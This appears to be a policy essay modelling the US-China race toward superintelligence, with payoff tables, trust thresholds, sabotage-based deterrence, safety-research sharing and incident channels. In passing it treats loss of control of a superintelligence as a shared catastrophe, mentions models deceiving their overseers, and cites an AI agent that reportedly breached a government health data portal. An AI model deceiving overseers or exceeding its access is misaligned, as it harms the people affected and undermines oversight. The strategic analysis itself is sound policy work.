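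They also explain why a state that knows the danger might race anyway. Suppose American officials are 90% sure that they could control a superintelligence. They think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, and they regard Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. By their estimates, building carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk, so they build. Appeals to the interests of humanity would not change their minds, but an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10% might, because holding back would then be safer even for self-interested officials.

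This model assumes that both states are security seekers, meaning they put survival first. A greedy China might value domination enough to race even if the United States held back, and then American trust would be misplaced. Katzke and Futerman could answer that greedy governments also want to survive and would fear war and loss of control. Whether that fear would outweigh their desire to dominate depends on how large the shared risk is.

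### How much the winner would gain

Advocates of restraint can dispute that the prize is enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a staircase of capability levels. Domination might require a lead of fifteen steps, whereas people who want to race tend to imagine one step that lets whoever reaches it dominate everyone below, including a rival only one step behind. A fifteen-step lead would be hard to open because distillation helps Chinese developers keep up, and they might also steal American models outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the most determined operations of the best-equipped states. A state that was still falling behind could turn to sabotage.

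A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

A fast takeoff could still give one state a wide lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state benefits from that lead only if it stays in control of the winning system, and that a fast takeoff makes control harder.

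This doubt about the prize is in tension with *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues that the danger of war comes from the belief that the prize is decisive. The two arguments apply to different cases. A race is very dangerous if the winner's advantage is overwhelming, and hardly worth running if it is small. Someone like Amodei can still answer that the advantage lies in between, large enough to matter but with risks that a careful leader could manage.

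Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a series of changes to the payoffs. The last column of the table shows the trust threshold that the formula gives for their numbers.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None: always race |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None: always race |
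| Doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

They ask readers to rely on the ranking of the outcomes, not the exact numbers. In the second row, a state still does better by racing alone than by sharing restraint, so the dangers of a race do not justify restraint by themselves. In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. Only the last row makes restraint sensible without complete trust. Its higher payoff for mutual restraint rests on the claim that cooperation would reduce the risks of AI, including the risk of war, more than two countries could by separately declining to race. Someone who doubts that Washington and Beijing can cooperate at all would use the third row instead.

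The closeness of the race also supports this conclusion. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched recent American systems at multi-step reasoning. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the release favors cooperation, though many Americans responded by calling for a faster race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent still has ten miles to go, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

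Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has no finish line and that each step ahead may be worth more than the last, as in a takeoff. They reply that this gives a country already well ahead more reason to race, but that two level countries gain little from the first steps and can easily match each other. Their argument therefore weakens as the American lead grows. It also matters who estimates the lead, because a government that thinks it is far ahead will see no reason to cancel.

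### Who says there is a race

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, written for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke dispute the assumption among supporters of racing that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see no Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project and describe a government more interested in spreading AI through its economy. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar judgement in October 2026. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not find China obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence.

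Proponents of this view fear that American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one. China's response would then seem to confirm the mistaken belief that provoked it, as in Robert Jervis's spiral model. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" for this reason.

He also studies who tells the story of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a co-author of his research on the subject, traces that story through a decade of lobbying. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement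 telling the president that America had to win the AI war. OpenAI's submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Anthropic and Google making similar appeals to competition.

A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and Transformer acknowledges that some of the people involved sincerely believe theirs. The lobbying record is better evidence of how Washington formed its view than of what China wants. But it gives officials a reason to check the claim independently, particularly since companies use it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites Chinese competition as a reason to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

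The evidence that the story affects China is thinner. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the AI Action Plan, whose opening line describes a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is the mechanism Rendall and colleagues have in mind, but one remark cannot show how strong it is.

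### From safety research to a moratorium

Restraint refers to very different policies in these papers. The mildest is for the United States to do more safety research and share the results. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing makes sense even with a greedy state. Underestimating China's ambition would do little harm here, as long as the research did not also make China's systems much more capable. Joint research would go further, and Rendall and colleagues suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

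Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive, and with control and tax revenue split equally between the two countries. Both countries would receive the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have to fear that the other would leap ahead. Each would need to be confident that the joint laboratory was ahead of any secret rival, but they would have to be open only about their best models. The plan deals with the fear of domination better than with misalignment, because a joint laboratory could build a dangerous system as quickly as a national one. It would also harm the United States if China were greedy, because it would give China the technology that export controls are meant to withhold.

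Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against developing superintelligence, perhaps with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They do not think states could control AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. They argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. The United States could keep its general lead in technology under such a treaty. But a superintelligence project was easier to distinguish from other AI work in 2024 than it is now. If AI systems increasingly help build their successors, as Amodei wrote in September, a company could approach superintelligence through its ordinary products, with no separate project for inspectors to find.

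A moratorium on all frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, would avoid that problem by covering those products too. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause on giant AI experiments in a 2023 open letter, and others have since proposed worldwide bans. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke such a ban. Katzke and Futerman think such threats may be unnecessary, because governments that understood the danger of a race would already fear the war it could cause.

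Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a moratorium. They question whether states could verify it or would accept the monitoring required. They also expect better algorithms to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so a moratorium might only buy time. They suggest that steering research towards technologies that favour defence may be more practical than limiting capabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include an agreement not to build AGI among the options, along with lesser ones such as shared rules for safety testing. They are undecided about deterring a race by threatening to sabotage a rival's projects.

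### If China will not hold back

All of this depends on leaders seeing the danger. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government that dismisses superintelligence has no reason to race for it. That is true of a leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction, but a leader can also expect it to be valuable and dismiss the danger, as Trump appears to. Such a leader believes the payoffs are those in the first row of the table, whatever they really are. A security-seeking Chinese government could make the same mistake, which is another reason it might not reciprocate American restraint.

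Katzke and Futerman's proposed remedy is a dialogue between Washington and Beijing in which officials and technical experts work out a shared view of the dangers. Their own example of the 10% and 20% risks suggests that this would not be enough, because well-informed officials can still decide to race if they think the other side will.

The case is harder if China would race whatever Washington did. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, the United States would then get a payoff of 0 for holding back and 1 for racing, so it should race. They do not commit to that conclusion, partly because catastrophes such as human extinction may be much worse than Chinese domination. If such catastrophes are that much worse, racing could be worse than letting China win.

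Their main reply is that nobody is certain to race regardless, and that American conduct affects what China does. They note that their tables omit this effect. To add it, suppose American racing would make China certain to race too. The United States could then no longer hope to race alone, and would have to compare a certain payoff of 1 from mutual racing with a chance of 5 from mutual restraint. It should hold back if it thought China at least 20% likely to do so, rather than 33%. In the third row, which leaves out the gains from cooperation, the threshold would fall further, from 100% to 33%.

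The case for restraint can hold even if China is not peaceful, but it depends heavily on American influence over China's choice. If Beijing has already decided, that influence is gone, and the remaining benefit of restraint is safety research that would help the United States even during a race.

### A race between companies

The two governments might also matter less than either side of this debate supposes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that American companies are racing one another for AGI and using the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify it. If so, China is a poor reason to hurry, but the companies would not slow down if an American president stopped talking about a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the relatively low level of government investment as a sign that no race is under way. But the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival has to respond to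 what they build, whoever pays for it.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although Transformer reports that they invest a fraction of what Western laboratories do. Even if both governments preferred restraint, American and Chinese companies could still approach superintelligence, and each government could mistake the other's failure to regulate for a decision to race.

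Restraint towards China therefore requires limits at home. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners on safety, and that this is far easier within one country than between countries. Opponents of such regulation have argued effectively that it would cause the United States to lose a race with China. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, and a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Officials who gave up that argument would find it easier to regulate American companies, but they would still face the same lobbying, and they would have to regulate before Beijing had anything to reciprocate.

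## The case for policies that limit the loss from either mistake

People who want to race and people who want restraint each risk one mistake to avoid the other. A third group looks for policies that would do tolerably well whether China is greedy or only wants to be safe. Jervis advised this approach in 1988 for states that cannot resolve their doubts about a rival.

Such a policy has to do better than average the losses from racing and restraint. In the worked example, racing leads to a loss of 0.3 if China is a security seeker, and restraint leads to a loss of 0.7 if China is greedy. Suppose a mixed policy leads to a loss of 0.1 against a security seeker and 0.2 against a greedy state. If the probability that China is a security seeker is 70%, racing and restraint both have an expected loss of 0.21, while the mixed policy's is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13. The mixed policy is the best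 of the three when that probability is between 50% and about 83%. Racing is best below that range, and restraint is best above it.

More generally, if a mixed policy loses *a* against a security seeker and *b* against a greedy state, it can be the best choice only if *a*/*F* + *b*/*M* is less than 1. A policy that loses half of *F* and half of *M* therefore gains nothing. If it loses 60% of each, either racing or restraint does better, whatever the probability that the state is greedy.

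### A state can be both greedy and afraid

Jervis's spiral model describes a frightened state that wants only security, while his deterrence model describes a greedy state that feels safe. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, treats greed and insecurity as separate, so a state can have both, one or neither. He considers the insecure greedy state the most important case that the two models miss. The table sketches how each kind of rival would probably respond to American policy.

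| China's type | Effect of firmness | Effect of reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Security seeker that feels safe | Adds little and may create fear | Changes little |
| Security seeker that feels threatened | Increases its fear and its arming | Reduces its reason to arm |
| Greedy state that feels safe | Deters it from expanding | Encourages further demands |
| Greedy state that feels threatened | Deters expansion for gain, but adds a defensive reason to expand | Removes the defensive reason, but may suggest weakness |

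The last row could well describe China, whose leaders might want Taiwan for reasons unrelated to safety and also fear that an American superintelligence would end Communist Party rule. Stronger defences on Taiwan would help deter an invasion without adding much to that fear. A promise not to overthrow the party would ease the fear, if Beijing believed it, without conceding anything on Taiwan. A commanding American lead in AI might also deter an invasion, but it would make the fear worse.

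Fear makes a greedy state more dangerous. Glaser, drawing on Van Evera's work, notes that insecure states are less willing to compromise, use more confrontational tactics in crises and have more reason to start a preventive war. He adds that believing a rival is both greedy and insecure can lead to the same policies as being unsure which of Jervis's models applies. American officials might therefore agree on a policy even if they disagree about China's motives. They would still need a rough idea of how ambitious and how frightened China is, because a mildly ambitious and badly frightened China calls for more reassurance than a confident and very ambitious one.

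Reassurance and firmness can also change who wins arguments inside the rival's government, even if no leader changes his mind. Glaser considers this another way military policy can affect a rival's aims. The Chinese conference participant described such an effect when complaining that the American AI Action Plan had made things harder for advocates of safety rules.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

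*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the most ambitious proposal of this kind. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who took out the newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war. They argue that great powers can deter one another from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging data centres.

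Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's reasoning for threatening to stop a rival's superintelligence project. A rival that builds superintelligence can threaten every other state's survival whether it keeps control of it or not, so other states have a motive to stop the project in both cases. The threat therefore covers misalignment, and a government can make it without first deciding whether its rival is greedy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would combine the threat with limits on the spread of advanced chips and enough investment to keep anyone else from reaching superintelligence first.

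In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for deterring artificial superintelligence (ASI) into three claims. He imagines that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though the same logic applies with the roles reversed. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70%. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that the threat would work as its supporters expect. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a plan can seem reasonable at each step and still probably fail.

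The threat works only if the rival sees the danger coming, which Delaney thinks is most likely if takeoff lasts months to years. The rival must be able to do real damage, and the leading state must believe that it would. Both sides also need some idea of what would trigger an attack, but a company can enlarge its data centres a little at a time, without a distinct event like a missile launch that would give its rival an obvious moment to act.

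Delaney offers two replies to the problem of the missing trigger. First, uncertainty can deter. Russia does not know exactly which aircraft or drones NATO would shoot down, but it would probably send more if it knew NATO would shoot down none. Second, a state could reveal its limits gradually. It might begin with cyberattacks, which are already common between rivals, and leave time to negotiate before anyone considered missiles.

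Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks the threat is neither credible nor safe. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. They added that a state could block the attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck, so the threat might encourage it to hurry. They also warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because each government would be watching for a moment that nobody can define.

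Delaney disagrees about the targets, writing that computing power is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. The two estimates are partly about different goals, because delaying the most advanced project by six months takes much less destruction than disabling a country's whole AI industry. A short delay might be enough in a close race, but it would not keep superintelligence out of reach for years unless the attacker kept striking or the two governments used the time to reach an agreement.

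The threat of a strike does the least harm if nobody carries it out. If China is a security seeker, a strike based on bad intelligence would start a war with a country that had no plan to dominate anyone, and even an unused threat would give Beijing reason to hide its data centres. If China is greedy, the threat might stop it from seeking a monopoly, but China could also make the same threat to slow the United States while continuing its own work. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate in that case, and that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

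Whether the bargain is worth the danger depends partly on values. Delaney compares a war that escalates to nuclear weapons, a joint slowdown that follows from the threat, and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Someone might accept some risk of strikes if they think misalignment is almost impossible to solve without a long pause, but would not if they expect American developers to solve it or think nuclear war would be far worse than losing the race.

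Mazarr would replace the threat with a "resilient equilibrium". The two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch foreign AI development closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against AI-enabled attacks. He argues that the case for hair-trigger threats rests on a misreading of the Cold War. In his view, the superpowers avoided war with each other because each could retaliate after being struck, so neither could gain by striking first.

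Most of these measures do little harm under either mistake. A security seeker has no reason to fear better protection for American hospitals and power stations, and a greedy state would find them harder to attack. Glaser similarly writes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the key features of cooperation, even when a state adopts it alone. Staying near the front of AI development is riskier because, although it protects the United States against a greedy China, it could reproduce the race in a milder form, with the same risk of losing control. Mazarr's answer depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, none of which lets one country dominate the others.

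### Sharing safety research

Rendall and colleagues' Cold War precedent for sharing involves nuclear safety devices. The best known are permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Soviet locks were in America's interest whatever the Kremlin's intentions. Even an aggressive Soviet leader would have wanted to decide for himself when to start a nuclear war, and a lock made it less likely that a rogue officer would start one without his approval.

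A lock also adds nothing to a warhead's range or explosive power. At most, a government that worries less about losing control of its weapons might spread them more widely. AI safety research is harder to separate from improvements in capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A method that makes a system follow its operator's instructions more reliably reduces one form of misalignment, but it also makes the system a more effective weapon for a greedy government.

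The risk of sharing AI safety information with China depends on what the United States shares. Descriptions of past incidents and evidence that a model deceives its overseers would help Chinese developers recognise a danger without helping them much to build a stronger system. Methods for testing models are riskier, because a detailed test of hacking skill could also be used to train a model to hack. Techniques for making models reliable carry the most risk, because they could remove an obstacle slowing China's military down.

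Evidence of danger and partial remedies might also change how fast China wanted to develop AI. In The New Indian Express's formal model, the trailing state slows down when it fears catastrophe more. If real governments behave the same way, evidence of danger should encourage caution, whereas a partial remedy could persuade Chinese leaders that it was safe to hurry. Remedies that worked would still lower the danger from every system China built, including those it was going to build anyway.

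The United States can start by sharing evidence and basic tests from its safety research, whether it believes China is a security seeker or greedy, and whether it is racing or holding back. If China is greedy, sharing this material would do the United States little harm, though sharing every technique could do much more. If China is a security seeker, withholding safety research would waste an easy way to protect both countries.

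The American government has proposed something close to this. On November 10, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech, in which he also mentioned practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. An exchange about testing would involve much less cooperation than joint research.

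### Contact in a crisis

An AI system that escapes its developer's control can look like a weapon to another country. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were Chinese and the system American, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether the United States had attacked it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that the problem is real, and Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

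U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not outlast the change of administration in Washington. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

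The two governments announced the details in September, after Xi's visit to Washington. Both official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026." The two governments used different terms because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence." China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, Mint reported, but it kept the old term. The difference in wording is minor for the channel, provided that both sides agree on what counts as an incident.

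Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that for that agreement to work, each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to set a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the job. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

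Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the interview he described the rule as covering "major" military operations. The rule would go well beyond the nuclear decisions covered in Lima, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. Nobody has said publicly which operations are major or how much a human must do to count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommended.

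The summit produced little else on AI. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the extent of the two leaders' public disagreement. AsiaOne's and VOA's reports on the results mention neither a separate session of the new dialogue nor a working incident channel.

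The American and Chinese armed forces already have a similar arrangement. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, their officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from it in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They think such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

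The maritime talks also show how easily contact can fail. They stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The two militaries lacked this forum for twenty months, when they had more reason than usual to use it. The militaries have since met twice a year. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they held a session the week of the Shenzhen summit, and that a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3.

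*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a design that could make the AI channel harder to break. The channel would be voluntary, carry only technical information and give neither country an advantage. Officials would use it routinely so that it would still work in an emergency. It would cover shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties, and leave openly hostile acts by either state to other channels.

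If China is a security seeker, such a channel could prevent a war that neither government wants. If China is greedy, it could use the channel to lie, for instance by reporting a deliberate attack as an accident. The United States would lose little by listening, as long as it checked the claim before relaxing its defences. China would have the same reason to doubt American messages, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. Routine use helps here too, because a record of accurate reports about small incidents would give each side some reason to believe the other about a large one.

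### How these measures look from Beijing

A measure that Americans regard as harmless under either mistake may not look harmless to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official who heard this alongside an offer to exchange safety tests might suspect the tests were another way to slow China down. American officials can be equally suspicious of Xi's calls for cooperation on safety, since Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours limits on AI because it is behind.

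Even hardening data centres against attack can look aggressive. Mazarr recommends it so that China will have nothing to gain from a first strike. Delaney, however, counts it among the steps a country would take if it preferred racing to a balance of mutual sabotage, because a state with protected data centres can race without fear of being stopped. Soviet leaders had a similar worry about American missile defences, which could have protected the United States from retaliation after a first strike of its own.

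The threat of sabotage is even harder to present as defensive. Glaser argues that a state is more likely to see bad intentions in its rival's offensive forces if the rival doesn't need them for security. A country that is behind in AI can say that sabotage is its only protection against permanent defeat, but the United States is ahead and needs it less. If the United States restricts China's access to chips, tries to reach superintelligence first and threatens to destroy any Chinese project that comes close, Beijing could reasonably conclude that it wants the monopoly it claims to be preventing. Glaser allows for other explanations, such as wanting something to trade in arms control talks, but a frightened government may not give them much weight.

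The threat would look less greedy if the United States left itself open to the same sabotage. Delaney suggests that supporters of mutual sabotage should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can see the work inside and disrupt it without killing many people. This would be a credible signal, because a state seeking a monopoly would be reluctant to leave its best project exposed. But weaker security would also make it easier for a greedy China to steal the models.

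## How shared misalignment risk changes the two costs

The worked example, which gave a trust threshold of 0.70, assumed that the winner of the race keeps control of the AI it builds. If the winner might lose control, both costs change. A false alarm costs more, because it starts a race that neither country needed and that could end in catastrophe. The change in the cost of a miss is harder to predict. A greedy China that races while the United States holds back might also lose control of its system, so American restraint does not keep Americans safe from misalignment. Published models of the AI race reach different conclusions about restraint largely because they make different assumptions on this point.

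### Adding catastrophe to the worked example

The numbers here illustrate the calculation and are not estimates. As before, the United States has a 70% chance of winning a race that ends safely, so *w* = 0.7. If China wins safely, the United States loses *D* = 1. If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, both countries lose *C*. (*C* and *D* now stand for losses, not for the moves "cooperate" and "defect".) When *C* is 1, catastrophe is as bad for the United States as Chinese domination, and when *C* is 5 it is five times as bad.

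A security-seeking China holds back if the United States does and races if the United States races. A greedy China always races. So either both countries hold back, both race, or only China races, and each situation has its own chance of catastrophe.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | Expected American loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | *q*₀ | *q*₀*C* |
| China races alone | *q*₁ | *q*₁*C* + (1 − *q*₁)*D* |
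| Both race | *q*₂ | *q*₂*C* + (1 − *q*₂)(1 − *w*)*D* |

A false alarm turns mutual restraint into a mutual race, so its cost is the third loss minus the first:

*F* = (*q*₂ − *q*₀)*C* + (1 − *q*₂)(1 − *w*)*D*.

A miss leaves China racing alone when the United States could have raced too, so its cost is the second loss minus the third:

*M* = (1 − *q*₁)*D* − (1 − *q*₂)(1 − *w*)*D* − (*q*₂ − *q*₁)*C*.

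If all three risks are zero, *F* is 0.3 and *M* is 0.7, as in the original example.

Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 2% under mutual restraint, 10% if China races alone and 20% if both race. Then *F* = 0.24 + 0.18*C* and *M* = 0.66 − 0.10*C*. The threshold falls to 0.57 when *C* is 1 and to 0.12 when *C* is 5. Above *C* = 6.6, *M* is negative, and restraint is better even if China is certain to race. Racing too would improve the United States' odds of escaping Chinese domination, but it would also add ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which would be much worse.

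Swapping the last two risks makes catastrophe 20% likely if China races alone and 10% likely if both race. Someone who thinks an American lead would leave more time for safety work might well believe this. The threshold is then 0.64 when *C* is 1 and 0.61 when *C* is 5, and it never falls below 0.56, however bad the catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe (China alone / both race) | Threshold at *C* = 1 | Threshold at *C* = 5 | As *C* grows further |
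|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 0.57 | 0.12 | Reaches 0 at *C* = 6.6 |
| 15% / 15% | 0.61 | 0.40 | Approaches 0 |
| 20% / 10% | 0.64 | 0.61 | Approaches 0.56 |

In the middle row, *C* drops out of the formula for *M*. A greedy China creates the same danger whatever the United States does, so that danger is no reason for the United States to race or to hold back. *F* still rises with *C*, because restraint toward a security-seeking China prevents a race.

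A shared danger therefore favours restraint strongly only if American racing adds to the total risk. In this example, it always does when China is a security seeker, because an American race sets off a Chinese one. When China is greedy, the effect depends on whether a second racer makes the outcome more or less dangerous.

The overall risk of a mutual race is the average of the risks from an American win and a Chinese win, weighted by each country's chance of winning. If competition pushes both countries to a 20% chance of losing control, the average is 20%. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China's risk stays at 20%, the American risk has to fall to about 6% to bring the average down to 10%, since 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.20 is roughly 0.10. American developers could be about three times as safe as Chinese ones while racing against them, but that is a strong assumption.

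### If winning is better than sharing restraint

In the example so far, winning a race gets the United States only the prize it would have kept under mutual restraint. Winning might bring more, such as power over China or control of an enormous market. If this extra gain is *G*, racing is worth (1 − *q*₂)*wG* more whichever type China is, so *F* falls and *M* rises by that amount.

Without misalignment, any gain above 0.43 makes *F* negative, and the United States should race no matter how much it trusts China. With the original risks of 2%, 10% and 20% and a gain of 0.5, the threshold is 0.86 when *C* is 1 and 0.34 when *C* is 5. A severe enough shared danger can thus make restraint reasonable for a country that would otherwise race regardless of trust. But if the gain is 1, as large as the original prize, no amount of trust is enough unless *C* exceeds about 1.8.

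*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses "deadlock" for a game in which both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint. It adds that a country favoured to win can be in a deadlock even if its rival is not. This fairly describes the position of an American official who thinks the United States is well ahead and sees little danger of losing control of AI.

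The post also works out when one side does better to stop racing if its rival is already holding back. It assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, and that a side that builds it either wins safely or loses control, which kills everyone. If catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, stopping is better when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). For a catastrophe nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The post uses this result to answer writers who claim that cooperation makes sense only if catastrophe is more likely than not.

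How bad it would be to lose the race does not enter that formula, but it does affect how much a state must trust its rival before restraint is worth the risk. In one example using the post's payoffs, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the race is even, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The trust threshold is then 0.44 if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 0.62 if losing is three times as bad. Fear of defeat can therefore keep two countries from risking restraint, even though it cannot make mutual restraint worse for either country than racing while the other holds back.

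### A danger that one racer is enough to cause

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two identical countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose the same amount, *c*.

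A country that accelerates while its rival is careful can expect to gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain exceeds the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, which has the structure of Jervis's Stag Hunt. Mutual care and mutual acceleration are then both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone. Suppose being first is worth 1 (*A*), being second is worth 0 (*B*), and a careful country facing an accelerating one has a 30% chance of being first (*x*). The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2, so mutual care can hold if *c* is above 0.2.

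With these payoffs, the trust threshold equals the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. The threshold is 0.5 if the cost is 0.4, and 0.1 if the cost is 2. It never reaches zero, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate should always do the same. The rival's acceleration already imposes the whole cost, so holding back would not reduce it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. It would then be closer to the first row of the table of thresholds.

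In a second version of the model, the countries repeatedly choose a pace of development until AGI arrives, and earn returns from ordinary AI products in the meantime. Cooperation is easier to sustain if careful development pays well before AGI and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because a country that breaks the arrangement can then lose benefits over many rounds. The conclusion still depends on both governments seeing the same risks and each being able to tell what the other is doing.

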